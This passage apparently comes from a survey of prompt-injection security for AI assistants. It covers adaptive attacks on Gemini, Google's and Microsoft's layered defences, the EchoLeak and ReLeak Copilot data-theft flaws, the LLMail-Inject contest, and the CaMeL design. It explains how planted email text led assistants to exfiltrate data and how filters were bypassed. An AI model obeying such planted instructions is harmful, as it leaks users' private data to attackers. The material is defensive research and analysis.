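In the adaptive test, the attacking software targeted Gemini with the defence in place and could revise its text in response to the results. Spotlighting and self-reflection, which had done well in the static test, became much less effective. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack across 24 pairings of the eight defences with different attack methods. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of them.

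In the other eight pairings, the adaptive attack did worse. It would be a mistake to conclude that those defences are safer against an attacker who knows about them, because that attacker could simply use the static attack. The true risk is at least as high as the better of the two results:

attacker's success rate ≥ max(static rate, adaptive rate).

A lower adaptive rate therefore means that the search failed to find something that already existed.

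The evidence on individual defences is also narrow, since the detailed results come from a single scenario with a calendar and a passport number. The same defences might do better or worse with other data or tools. But one scenario is enough to show that a static test can be badly misleading, and Google DeepMind writes in its summary that relying on such tests gives "a false sense of security".

Later work supports this beyond Gemini. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they examined, including many that had done very well in their original tests.

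### Training Gemini 2.5 on attacks

For Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind turned to a model-level defence. It calls the process "model hardening", and it is a form of adversarial training applied to a model that already works. It has three steps:

1. The researchers assemble a large set of realistic scenarios in which a user asks for something and Gemini has to read outside material to do it.
2. Automated red-teaming software writes planted instructions for these scenarios and keeps those that are effective at getting sensitive information.
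3. The researchers fine-tune Gemini (train it further) on the attacked scenarios, with the correct answer to the user's original request as the target.

The third step trains Gemini on the correct answer, which teaches it to ignore the planted instruction and continue with the user's task. If the training had rewarded Gemini for refusing whenever it saw a suspicious instruction, anyone could have stopped the assistant from working by sending an email containing one, which would have replaced a privacy problem with an availability problem. Google DeepMind reports that the training did not significantly reduce Gemini's performance on normal tasks.

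The training reduced the success rate of old attacks from 92% to 18%. This static result is likely to overstate the protection a user would get, for two reasons. The training used attacks similar to those in the test. Also, attacks that software has tuned to one model tend to work less well against any other model, even one without extra security training, which may explain part of the drop.

New attacks, adapted to the trained model, were much more successful. In one calendar scenario they succeeded in 94.6% of the test conversations. That was among the worst results for the defence, and we can infer little from it about the average scenario. But attackers can choose the scenario, so a low average success rate would be of limited reassurance to someone whose calendar accepts invitations from strangers.

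The 18% is relevant to attackers who copy something that worked last year, as many real attackers probably do, and the 94.6% to attackers with the patience and skill to work against the current model. Anyone can open a Gemini account and practise on it, so a company can't assume that skilled attackers lack the opportunity.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that the trained model did better with an added defence than alone. The added defence must therefore have stopped some of the attacks that got past the training. This is the most useful result for someone designing a service, because a defence can be worth adding even if it is too weak to rely on alone.

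Google DeepMind says that no model is completely immune to attack and that it aims to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex. Its red-teaming software keeps attacking Gemini, and successful attacks can become training data for later versions. OpenAI has since gone further by also training the attacking model. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and elsewhere, limits what a model can do after an attack has manipulated it.

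### The layers in the product

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published a month after the DeepMind report, describes five defenses that supplement the hardened model in Workspace and the Gemini app.

The first is a set of content classifiers that check emails and files for planted instructions. Google built them using a catalogue of vulnerabilities, many of which outside researchers had reported through its reward programme. If every item that Gemini needs contains malicious instructions, the service blocks the answer. If only some do, it leaves those items out and answers from the rest. This is more useful to the user than refusing the whole request, since someone with one malicious email among forty can still get a summary of the other 39.

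Gmail's older filters have already run by then. Google says they block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure doesn't measure how well they block prompt injections, and a short, polite email to one person may have none of the features of spam.

The second addition, which Google calls "security thought reinforcement", places instructions around the retrieved content to remind the model to do the user's task and ignore any other commands. It also adds a reasoning step in which the service can still block an answer that passed the classifiers. The technique resembles the prompt changes DeepMind had tested, so an adaptive attacker may be able to weaken it too.

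The third works on Gemini's answer. The service never displays images from outside addresses, because loading one sends a request that can carry private data to someone else's server, even if the user clicks nothing. EchoLeak, a flaw in a Microsoft assistant, involved images of this kind. The service also checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a note that it has removed a link.

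Fourth, Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions. In Google's example, a user asks it to delete everything on Saturday's calendar, and Gemini lists the three events before deleting them. Seeing the events' names gives a busy person a chance to notice a mistake, whereas they would answer "Delete three events?" without thinking. Google does not say which other actions need confirmation, so it is unclear how many of the tool calls in DeepMind's tests would have required it.

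The fifth addition is a notice that tells users when a defence has acted and links to an explanation. *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, a Google help page, explains that an honest user might need one because attackers can share malicious content with a person who then refers Gemini to it without knowing what it contains.

Such notices seem to conflict with McKenzie and colleagues' advice not to reveal which layer blocked a request, but that advice concerned attacks by the user. Here the user is the likely victim, and an attacker who sends an email does not see the notice on the recipient's screen. The notice can still help attackers who practise on their own accounts, where they do see it.

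The layers act at different points in an attack on a user's private data:

| What the attack needs | Defences that could prevent it |
|---|---|
| Gemini reads the planted text | Gmail's filters, content classifiers |
| Gemini follows it | Model hardening, security thought reinforcement |
| The data leaves the service | Image blocking, link removal, user confirmation |

The defences in the first two rows have to recognise an attack or resist its wording, so they may fail against the same attacks. Image blocking doesn't need to do either, but it helps only if the attack relies on an external image. Link removal depends partly on recognition, since Google must have reason to suspect the address.

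None of the five additions limits what Gemini can read. An assistant that is useful because it can search all of a person's mail can also read any private information in it.

### How Google maintains the layers

By April 2026, Google was describing these defences as needing constant maintenance. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

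Google first looks for new attacks, using human red-teamers, automated red-teaming, outside researchers and public reports of attacks. Outside researchers can earn rewards, and Google invites some to live events where they attack unreleased features. Staff reproduce each new vulnerability, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and effect, and assign it to someone. It then goes into a central catalogue.

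A classifier trained only on a catalogue of known attacks could learn to spot those exact examples and little else, so Google uses a system called Simula to generate synthetic variants of each attack. Gavish says the faster workflow has increased synthetic data generation by 75%, though this figure does not directly measure security.

Google then updates four kinds of defence, which differ in how quickly they can change:

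- **Fixed rules** cover user confirmation, links, and which tool calls may follow one another. A central policy engine applies them, and staff can change them by editing a configuration.
- **Machine-learning defences**, such as the content classifiers, need retraining on the new variants.
- **Defences that use a language model** need new instructions, which staff revise and test repeatedly.
- **Gemini itself** needs further hardening with the new attack patterns.

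The policy engine lets staff respond to an attack the day somebody reports it. For instance, they can add a rule that blocks any text matching a certain pattern. Such a rule is quick and predictable but may stop only one version of the attack. Like the resizing defences that Gao and colleagues criticised, it leaves the underlying fault in place. Gavish presents these rules as point fixes for immediate threats, with retraining to follow, which is a reasonable way to use them.

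Rules about sequences of tool calls can be more general. Reading an email and sending one are each harmless, but an agent might need to check with the user before emailing a new address straight after reading a stranger's message. Such a rule depends on the agent's actions, however the attacker phrased the instruction. It can also flag honest tasks that have the same sequence, as when a user asks Gemini to reply to a new customer.

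### Testing with and without each defence

To measure whether an update helps, Google simulates attacks on Workspace applications such as Gmail and Docs, using the synthetic variants and a standard set of test material. It runs the whole simulation twice, once with the new or changed defence and once without it. The difference is the benefit:

benefit = attack success rate without the defence − attack success rate with it.

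This is a much better test of a service than DeepMind's, because the other layers are present, so the result shows what a defence adds to them.

However, the method can undervalue a defence that serves as a backup. Suppose a classifier and a fixed rule both stop the same 95 attacks out of 100. Five attacks succeed with both in place, and five still succeed with either one switched off, so each appears worthless. But if a team removed both because of these results, all 100 attacks would succeed. Testing combinations as well would reveal the problem, but five defences have 32 on-off combinations, and each needs its own run of the simulation.

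Test results also depend on how much the test attacks differ from those used in training. Google keeps separate sets of synthetic data for training and validation, so a classifier is never tested on an example it was trained on. But if variants of the same catalogued attack end up in both sets, the test mainly measures how well the classifier recognises variants of attacks in its training data. Keeping every variant of some attacks out of the training data would make the test harder. Gavish does not say how Google divides the data.

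As Gavish describes it, the simulation uses attacks generated beforehand, so it is closer to a static test than an adaptive one. Google also uses automated red-teaming that revises its attacks, but to discover new vulnerabilities. DeepMind's own results are a reason to combine the two by testing the service, with every layer in place, against an attacker that adapts to it.

Gavish reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work. The post gives no attack success rates, either for the whole service or for any single defence, and no figures for legitimate emails that the classifiers wrongly exclude. Outsiders can therefore judge the method but not how well it works. Google can fairly keep some details private, since a table of the weakest applications would help attackers, but an overall rate would reveal much less.

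### Gemini 4

Google has since released a new generation of models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first of them on 30 September. It is meant for coding, cyber defence and "enterprise knowledge work", which involves reading many documents written by other people.

According to Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, Google reported at launch that Argon led a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The attack success rate, the main published figure on prompt injection, was 0.7% "across 15 adaptive attempts".

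That phrase has two possible meanings. If 0.7% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, Argon is very robust on this benchmark. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed in

1 − (0.993)^15 ≈ 10%

of cases. The first reading seems more natural, because there would be little reason to mention the number of attempts otherwise.

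Either way, the result suggests considerable progress since Gemini 2.5. It is not directly comparable with the 94.6%, which came from one especially bad scenario and a different set of attacks. It also comes from testing the model on a benchmark, and Google has not published an equivalent result for Argon inside Workspace.

Much of what Google has added around Argon addresses a different threat model. Future AGI describes smaller models that screen requests and the conversation so far, probes that read Argon's internal state, and monitoring that can stop an agent partway through a task. These are tied to safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and so resemble the classifiers around Claude. According to Future AGI, Google's safety post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) names dangerous requests disguised as harmless stories as one target.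 The part on adversarial robustness in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological harm, subjects that don't include an instruction to forward someone's mail.

The evidence on Gemini 4 Carbon, a later and stronger model, comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by the security company PromptArmor. It tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether an attacker can steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Carbon. The company has an interest in finding weaknesses that others miss, but if its claim is right, the other benchmarks have become too easy to measure further improvement, and the remaining failures may be in longer tasks with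 more outside material.

Developers who build their own assistants on Gemini do not necessarily get Workspace's protections with the model. Google's API offers five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Future AGI points out that all five are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later, and that they do not distinguish retrieved text from the user's own words. It recommends checking retrieved text separately and restricting each tool. Future AGI sells such checks, but its advice matches Google's practice in its own product.

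The model behind such an assistant can also change without any action by the assistant's developer. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its cheaper models, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who had tested an email assistant on the older model in September would have needed to test it again.

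## A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and a public test of email assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot does much the same job as Gemini in Workspace. It answers an employee's questions using the company's email, documents and chats, some of which come from strangers. Google has published little about how its layers of defense fail in practice, but in a well-documented case from 2025, all the relevant layers in Copilot failed together.

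### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public on 11 June. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

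The attacker in this case is an outsider who can send email to an employee but cannot use Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why researchers call the attack "zero-click". The attack still requires the employee to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

The flaw put at risk any data that Copilot had gathered to answer the question. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Aim Labs showed that the data could include internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers, and that neither the user nor the company's administrators would see any sign of the leak.

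Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the stronger claim that attackers did not access sensitive user data. The only known use of EchoLeak was the researchers' demonstration.

Reddy and Gujral call the Copilot flaw the first known case of a prompt injection that caused concrete data theft in a production system, but the software developer Simon Willison described it as an extended version of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Those products all combined access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. The main difference was that the victim did not have to click anything.

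### Three protections with narrow jobs

Microsoft had expected indirect prompt injections and had put several protections around Copilot. Three of them should have stopped this one:

| Protection | Its job | What its designers had to assume | Why the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Flag retrieved text that contains instructions for the assistant | Planted instructions look different from ordinary mail | Office email is full of ordinary requests |
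| Link handling | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | Links appear in the notation that the filter searches for | The software that displayed the answers also understood other notations |
| Browser content rules | Load images only from approved addresses | An approved address will not pass data on to anyone else | One approved Microsoft service fetched content from other addresses on request |

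The attack needed all three protections to fail. The other two protections' weaknesses would not have mattered if the classifier had caught the email, and an attacker would still have needed the employee to click a link if the browser rules had worked.

The browser rules failed independently of the classifier, since the wording that got past the classifier had no effect on the rules. But this independence protects less against a patient attacker, who can study each layer and look for a separate flaw in it. Aim Labs did this as a research project and didn't have to rely on luck in a single attempt.

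The service needed to guarantee that a stranger's email could not cause private data to leave the company, but no layer was designed to do that. The classifier looked for suspicious wording, the link filter looked for a certain notation, and the browser checked only the first address a request went to. Data could still get out when each layer worked more or less as designed.

Copilot's access permissions had the same problem. They limit Copilot to what the employee may read, and EchoLeak stayed within that limit, but Copilot was using the employee's access while following an outsider's instructions. According to TechRepublic, the researchers stressed that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

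Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend separating outside text from internal documents in the model's input, and basing access on where an instruction came from. Some agent designs track the source of every piece of data for this purpose. They also note that Microsoft has started removing certain links and images from outside content. This makes the known attack harder, but it does not make any layer responsible for separating outside text or checking where instructions came from.

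### Microsoft's layered defence

In July 2025, the month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) explained its approach in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. The post distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail even if the model does what the attacker wants.

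Microsoft prefers guarantees but says it cannot have them everywhere, because nobody knows how to detect every injection with certainty. It therefore uses probabilistic defences to reduce the number of injections that work, and deterministic ones to limit the damage from the rest.

The first probabilistic defence is spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and which Google DeepMind also tried on Gemini. Microsoft developed three versions. One puts random markers before and after the untrusted text, another inserts a special symbol throughout it, and the third converts it into a simple code that the model can still read. In each version, the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The versions differ in how easy they are to implement, how well they prevent injections, and how much they interfere with the user's task.

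The second is detection, since marking alone will not stop every injection. A classifier called Prompt Shields examines text before it can influence the answer. Microsoft trains it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. If it flags text, the application can block the text or respond in another way. Alerts also go to Microsoft's security software, where a company's staff can compare them with other incidents to see whether they belong to a larger attack.

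The deterministic defences apply after an injection has succeeded. Copilot blocks some known ways of sending data out, including certain images and untrusted links. Microsoft compares this to operating system protections that stop attackers from exploiting a programming error. Administrators can also label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which reduces the data an attacker could steal.

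Where a risk remains, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This is somewhat less convenient for the user, but the inconvenience is limited because most people would want to read the draft anyway.

In separate guidance, Microsoft gives much the same advice as Vassilev and colleagues, which is to assume that injections will happen and design systems that contain them. This is the right starting point, and it answers the main criticism of the classifier. But a deterministic rule that blocks one way of getting data out does not guarantee that others are blocked, and Microsoft claims in its post only to block known methods. The link filter and browser rules that EchoLeak bypassed were also deterministic, and they failed because they covered too little.

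### New features and new leaks in 2026

Later flaws in Copilot support that concern. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click ways to steal data through Copilot. The team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, did the research.

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three attacks. The data left through images in Copilot's answers in one attack, files that Copilot created in another, and its tool for running code in the third. The image route again involved a Microsoft service that passed data on to an outside address. The code tool was supposed to run in a sandbox with no network access, but the sandbox failed to keep the data in.

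Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the one in the code tool on 17 September, four to seven weeks later, and the other two in mid-November, after about 12 to 16 weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also reports that Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. Researchers disclosed at least two other Copilot flaws in 2026, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, which also combined several weaknesses.

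ReLeak extends the lesson of EchoLeak to features added later. Even if Microsoft had blocked every route by which data could leave Copilot in 2025, each ability added since then to write a file, run a program or load something from the internet may have opened another. Blocking routes one at a time works only if somebody rechecks all of them whenever the product changes. The alternative is to restrict what the assistant may do after it reads a stranger's text, which would also make it less useful.

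Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". The company sells AI security products, so it has a reason to say this, but three successful attacks on a product whose maker had published a detailed defence are fairly strong evidence for the claim.

### A public contest with a simulated assistant

Flaws like these show that an attack is possible, but not how often attacks fail or which layer stops them. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest that measured both. Researchers from Microsoft and several academic institutes built a simulated email assistant and invited people to attack it by sending it messages.

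The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 participants in 292 teams. The second ran in March and April 2025 and added 218 more participants. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, of which about 208,000 were distinct.

The contest had four tasks. In the first two, the simulated user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, and the attacker's message was always among them. In the third, the user asked about a topic, so the attacker's message also had to rank among the ten most relevant emails. In these three tasks, the attacker tried to make the assistant send a fixed word to a certain address. The fourth task was like the third, except that the attacker had to make the assistant send a profit forecast from somebody else's email.

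An attack counted only if the assistant retrieved the message, no active detector flagged it, and the model called the email tool with the correct address and content. The organisers used two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and five defences:

- **Spotlighting**, in a version that marks the untrusted text throughout.
- **Prompt Shields**, the text classifier that Microsoft also sells to customers.
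- **TaskTracker**, a probe that compares a model's internal state before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether it has drifted from the user's task.
- **An LLM judge**, a language model with instructions to look for injections.
- **All four together.**

Four tasks, two models and five defences made 40 combinations. The test was adaptive, since participants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked, and after each submission they learned which stages it had passed. They could not see the assistant's answers, its system prompt or the exact name of the email tool.

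### Success at each stage

The organisers recorded what the model did with an email even when a detector had flagged it. A real service would normally stop there, and nobody would learn whether the attack would have worked. In the first phase, about 362,000 of 371,000 submissions were retrieved. The table follows them from there, in rounded numbers:

| Stage | Not flagged | Flagged by a detector |
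|---|---|---|
| Assistant retrieved the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also correct | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 in the bottom left counted as successes, so the attack success rate was about 0.8% of submissions. It is the product of the rates at each stage:

0.976 (retrieved) × 0.497 (not flagged) × 0.040 (tool called) × 0.417 (details correct) ≈ 0.008.

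A developer could not tell from the final rate alone which part of the service stopped the attacks. Retrieval stopped hardly any, so a developer should not count on a malicious email getting lost among the others. The detectors stopped 88% of the emails that would otherwise have succeeded (21,400 of 24,400, as the right-hand column shows), though they stopped only about half of all the emails that reached them.

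The detectors were therefore much better at catching dangerous emails than at catching submissions in general. Without them, 6.6% of submissions would have succeeded. If they had missed dangerous emails as often as they missed the rest, the final rate would have been about 3.3%, four times the actual rate. Layers of defense often miss the same attacks, but here the correlation between them helped the defender.

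Abdelnabi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off for the attacker, since an instruction clear enough for the model to obey is also easier for a detector to recognise. The model called the email tool for 19% of the flagged emails and 4% of the unflagged ones. Part of that gap may arise because the figures combine all the defences. Spotlighting doesn't flag anything, so attacks it defeated would appear in the left-hand column as unflagged emails that failed.

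The stages also show harm that the final score leaves out. In 4,200 cases, the assistant called the tool without triggering any detector but got the address or content wrong. The contest counted these as failed attacks because the attacker did not get what they wanted. But the assistant had still tried to send an email the user hadn't asked for, and in about 3,100 of those cases the address was the attacker's.

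Google's tests compare results with and without each defence. Stage-by-stage scoring gets much of the same information from one run. It also doesn't make a backup layer look worthless, because the record can show that two detectors both flagged an email. But the record can't show how attackers would change their emails if one of the detectors were removed.

### Combining the defences

The share of successful submissions is a poor way to compare defences, because it depends on where participants chose to spend their time. A team might fail hundreds of times against one defence and then reuse what it had learned on the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated a team success rate:

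team success rate = teams that succeeded at least once / teams that tried.

The table gives this rate for the fourth task with GPT-4o-mini. The third column is an average over all four tasks and both models, and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. For the last column, the researchers replayed 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made a model call the email tool.

| Defence | Team success rate | Average attempts before first success | Share of replayed attacks caught |
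|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker (original version) | 44% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| Combined | 17% | – | 99.8% |

The combined defence was clearly the best. Its two figures cover slightly different sets of defences, because the replay left out spotlighting and used two versions of TaskTracker.

The row for the LLM judge is the most instructive. The judge caught 99.4% of the replayed attacks, but 32% of the teams that attacked it directly in the same contest beat it. The first figure is close to a static result, because participants had presumably written most of the replayed attacks with some other defence in mind, while the second is an adaptive result.

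Combining the defences also helped less than their separate results would suggest. If the four defences had failed independently, about 4% of teams would have beaten all of them (0.60 × 0.53 × 0.44 × 0.32), but 17% did. One likely reason is that teams differed in skill, so a team that could beat one defence was more likely to beat the next. The number of teams was probably small, so these rates are rough.

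The replay shows the same pattern with much larger numbers. The judge missed about 150 of the 25,323 attacks. Based on their separate miss rates, the classifier and the two versions of TaskTracker should together have missed about two of those, but they missed about 50. Emails that fool a judge evidently tend to fool other detectors too, though the other detectors are still worth having because they caught two-thirds of the attacks the judge missed.

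For the second phase, the organisers updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's instructions. They also strengthened the system prompt, removed special symbols from incoming text, and blocked attacks that resembled those from the first phase. No submission then beat the full set of defences with GPT-4o-mini. The result is encouraging, but the organisers made all these changes at once, so Abdelnabi and colleagues cannot say which change was responsible. The second phase was also shorter and had about a quarter as many submissions as the first.

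The attacks seem to have improved. The original text classifier caught 60.4% of the first phase's attacks when they were replayed, but only 42.5% of the second's. The judge's rate fell only slightly, to 96.5%. The organisers think the classifier performs poorly because real emails often contain instructions, and it can't distinguish those meant for the user from those meant for the assistant. They suggest that detectors should check who an instruction is for and whether the user asked for the action. A judge can do this to some extent, but it costs much more to run.

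### Honest mail and newer models

The organisers set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails in their calibration data. A rate close to that limit would be impractical, because someone who received 40 emails in a morning would lose about two of them. In the replay, the organisers used stricter thresholds for the classifier and TaskTracker, and none of the detectors flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails. However, the calibration set contained only 300 of these emails, and zero false alarms in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

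Spotlighting raised a different doubt about usefulness. Almost no attack got past it when Phi-3 had a long list of emails to read, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect this was because the model could not properly process the marked text. They therefore consider the GPT-4o-mini results more realistic. GPT-4o-mini was also harder to attack overall, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by source. To the organisers' surprise, it resisted best when it had only two emails to read.

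After the contest, the researchers tried the collected attacks on models that participants had never targeted. These tests used no detectors and counted unauthorised tool calls. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. On earlier benchmarks for agents, the success rate against GPT-5 had been at most 0.2%. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from below 5% on earlier benchmarks to 32% in these tests. The earlier benchmarks mostly contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks built from fixed templates, and a model can do well on them without being robust to attacks that people write.

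The newest models in the study did better. Of 500 new attacks that a language model had written, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. The researchers did not adapt those attacks to either model, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

The contest covered only one kind of harm, an email that the assistant sends without permission. Outlook requires the user to approve every draft, so a person could have stopped each of those emails even if the detectors had missed the attack. That rule would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the data left while Copilot was displaying an answer. The contest's scoring would not have counted EchoLeak as a successful attack either, because Copilot never had to call an email tool.

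## An agent design that limits what a deceived model can do

Microsoft's link filter and image rules each blocked one way for data to leave Copilot, but researchers kept finding others. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues assume that planted text will sometimes deceive a model, so their system, CaMeL, restricts what the agent can do when that happens. CaMeL is a system-level defence because it leaves the model unchanged, unlike Google's adversarial training for Gemini.

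The threat model is the usual one for indirect prompt injection, with an honest user and an attacker who controls some of the text the agent reads.

### Two models and an interpreter

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the design to his 2023 proposal to split an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and stores its answers in named variables. The privileged model can pass these variables to a tool without reading their contents.

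Planted text then can't start a tool call directly, but it can still corrupt an answer. If the user wants a document sent to an address in some meeting notes, a planted instruction in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the document there. CaMeL's designers pointed out this flaw and added software to address it.

CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

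1. The privileged model writes a program for the whole task, in a restricted version of Python, before anything has been read.
2. When the program needs information from outside text, it calls the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value that the program derives from other values inherits their tags.
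4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy for that tool. It then allows the call, blocks it, or asks the user.

Security engineers call such tags capabilities, and CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning".

The split also improves privacy because the company that runs the privileged model sees only the user's request, never the emails or files. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it.

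### Sending Bob a document

In an example Willison takes from the CaMeL paper, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting. The user says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

Suppose the policies let the assistant read any of the user's files. They let it send a document without asking only if the address is on a trusted list, and they never let a document go to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The program then has five calls:

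| Call | Source of its inputs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The user's request | Allowed |
| Extract Bob's address | The notes | Allowed, since the quarantined model has no tools |
| Extract the document's name | The notes | Allowed for the same reason |
| Fetch the document | The notes | Allowed, since it only reads a file |
| Send the document to the address | The notes and the document | Depends on the address and the document |

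If Bob's address is on the trusted list and he may read the document, the interpreter allows the last call. If the address is unknown but the document has no restrictions, the interpreter asks the user. If the document is only for the personnel department and Bob doesn't work there, the interpreter blocks the call.

Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the notes that makes the quarantined model return a stranger's address. The program still has the same five calls, but the last one has an unknown recipient, so the user gets a request to approve it. The attacker has deceived the model but gets the document only if the user approves.

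### What the design guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines this as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a tool call to the plan.

This holds however persuasive the text is, because the model that writes the program never reads the text. An attacker therefore can't add a tool call by repeatedly rewording the attack, a method that defeated several of the defences Google DeepMind tried on Gemini.

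But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the content is true. If a user asks for a summary of forty emails, text in one of them can make the quarantined model write a false summary, and no policy will block it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the content of that email, though not its recipient.

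In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out two more gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's request, although an attacker may have tricked the user into entering it. It also doesn't check the final answer, so a planted instruction can reach the user, who may follow it.

Protection against leaks depends on the policies and on the interpreter's tracking, and both can be wrong. For example, a policy that trusts every address in the company won't stop a leak to a colleague whose account an attacker controls. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found programs in which CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a secret. They also note that no theorem shows CaMeL's tracking is sound, and CaMeL's designers acknowledge that proving this is a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its tracking sound with the proof checker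 Lean. Their guarantee still depends on the developer labeling each source correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that some of the same researchers had built a year earlier. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulate an office workspace, a Slack chat service, a travel agency and an online bank. They wrote 97 tasks for an honest user, such as paying a bill that is stored in a file, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

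(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

A later version has 14 attacker goals in the workspace instead of six, which brings the total to 949.

Ordinary code decides whether each side succeeded by comparing the simulated environment before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might deceive the judge as well. Besides the attack success rate, which here is a share of test cases, they report two measures:

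- **Benign utility** is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

The designers wanted other researchers to add adaptive attacks, but many studies use only the fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed tests often overstate how well defences work, although some system-level defences remain effective in adaptive tests too. It also reports that vaguely worded tasks are the most vulnerable.

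### Security, usefulness and cost

Two studies allow a comparison between CaMeL and an undefended agent on AgentDojo:

| | GPT-4o | 15 open-weight models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, undefended | 83.0% | 59.4% |
| Tasks completed with CaMeL | 53.6% | 24.9% |
| Attack success rate, undefended | 57.7% | 16.7% |
| Attack success rate with CaMeL | 0% | 0.1% |

The GPT-4o figures come from Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They ran the undefended agent themselves but took CaMeL's results from its designers, so the two sets may not be perfectly comparable. The other column is from Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, who tested mostly small models, with up to 12 billion parameters.

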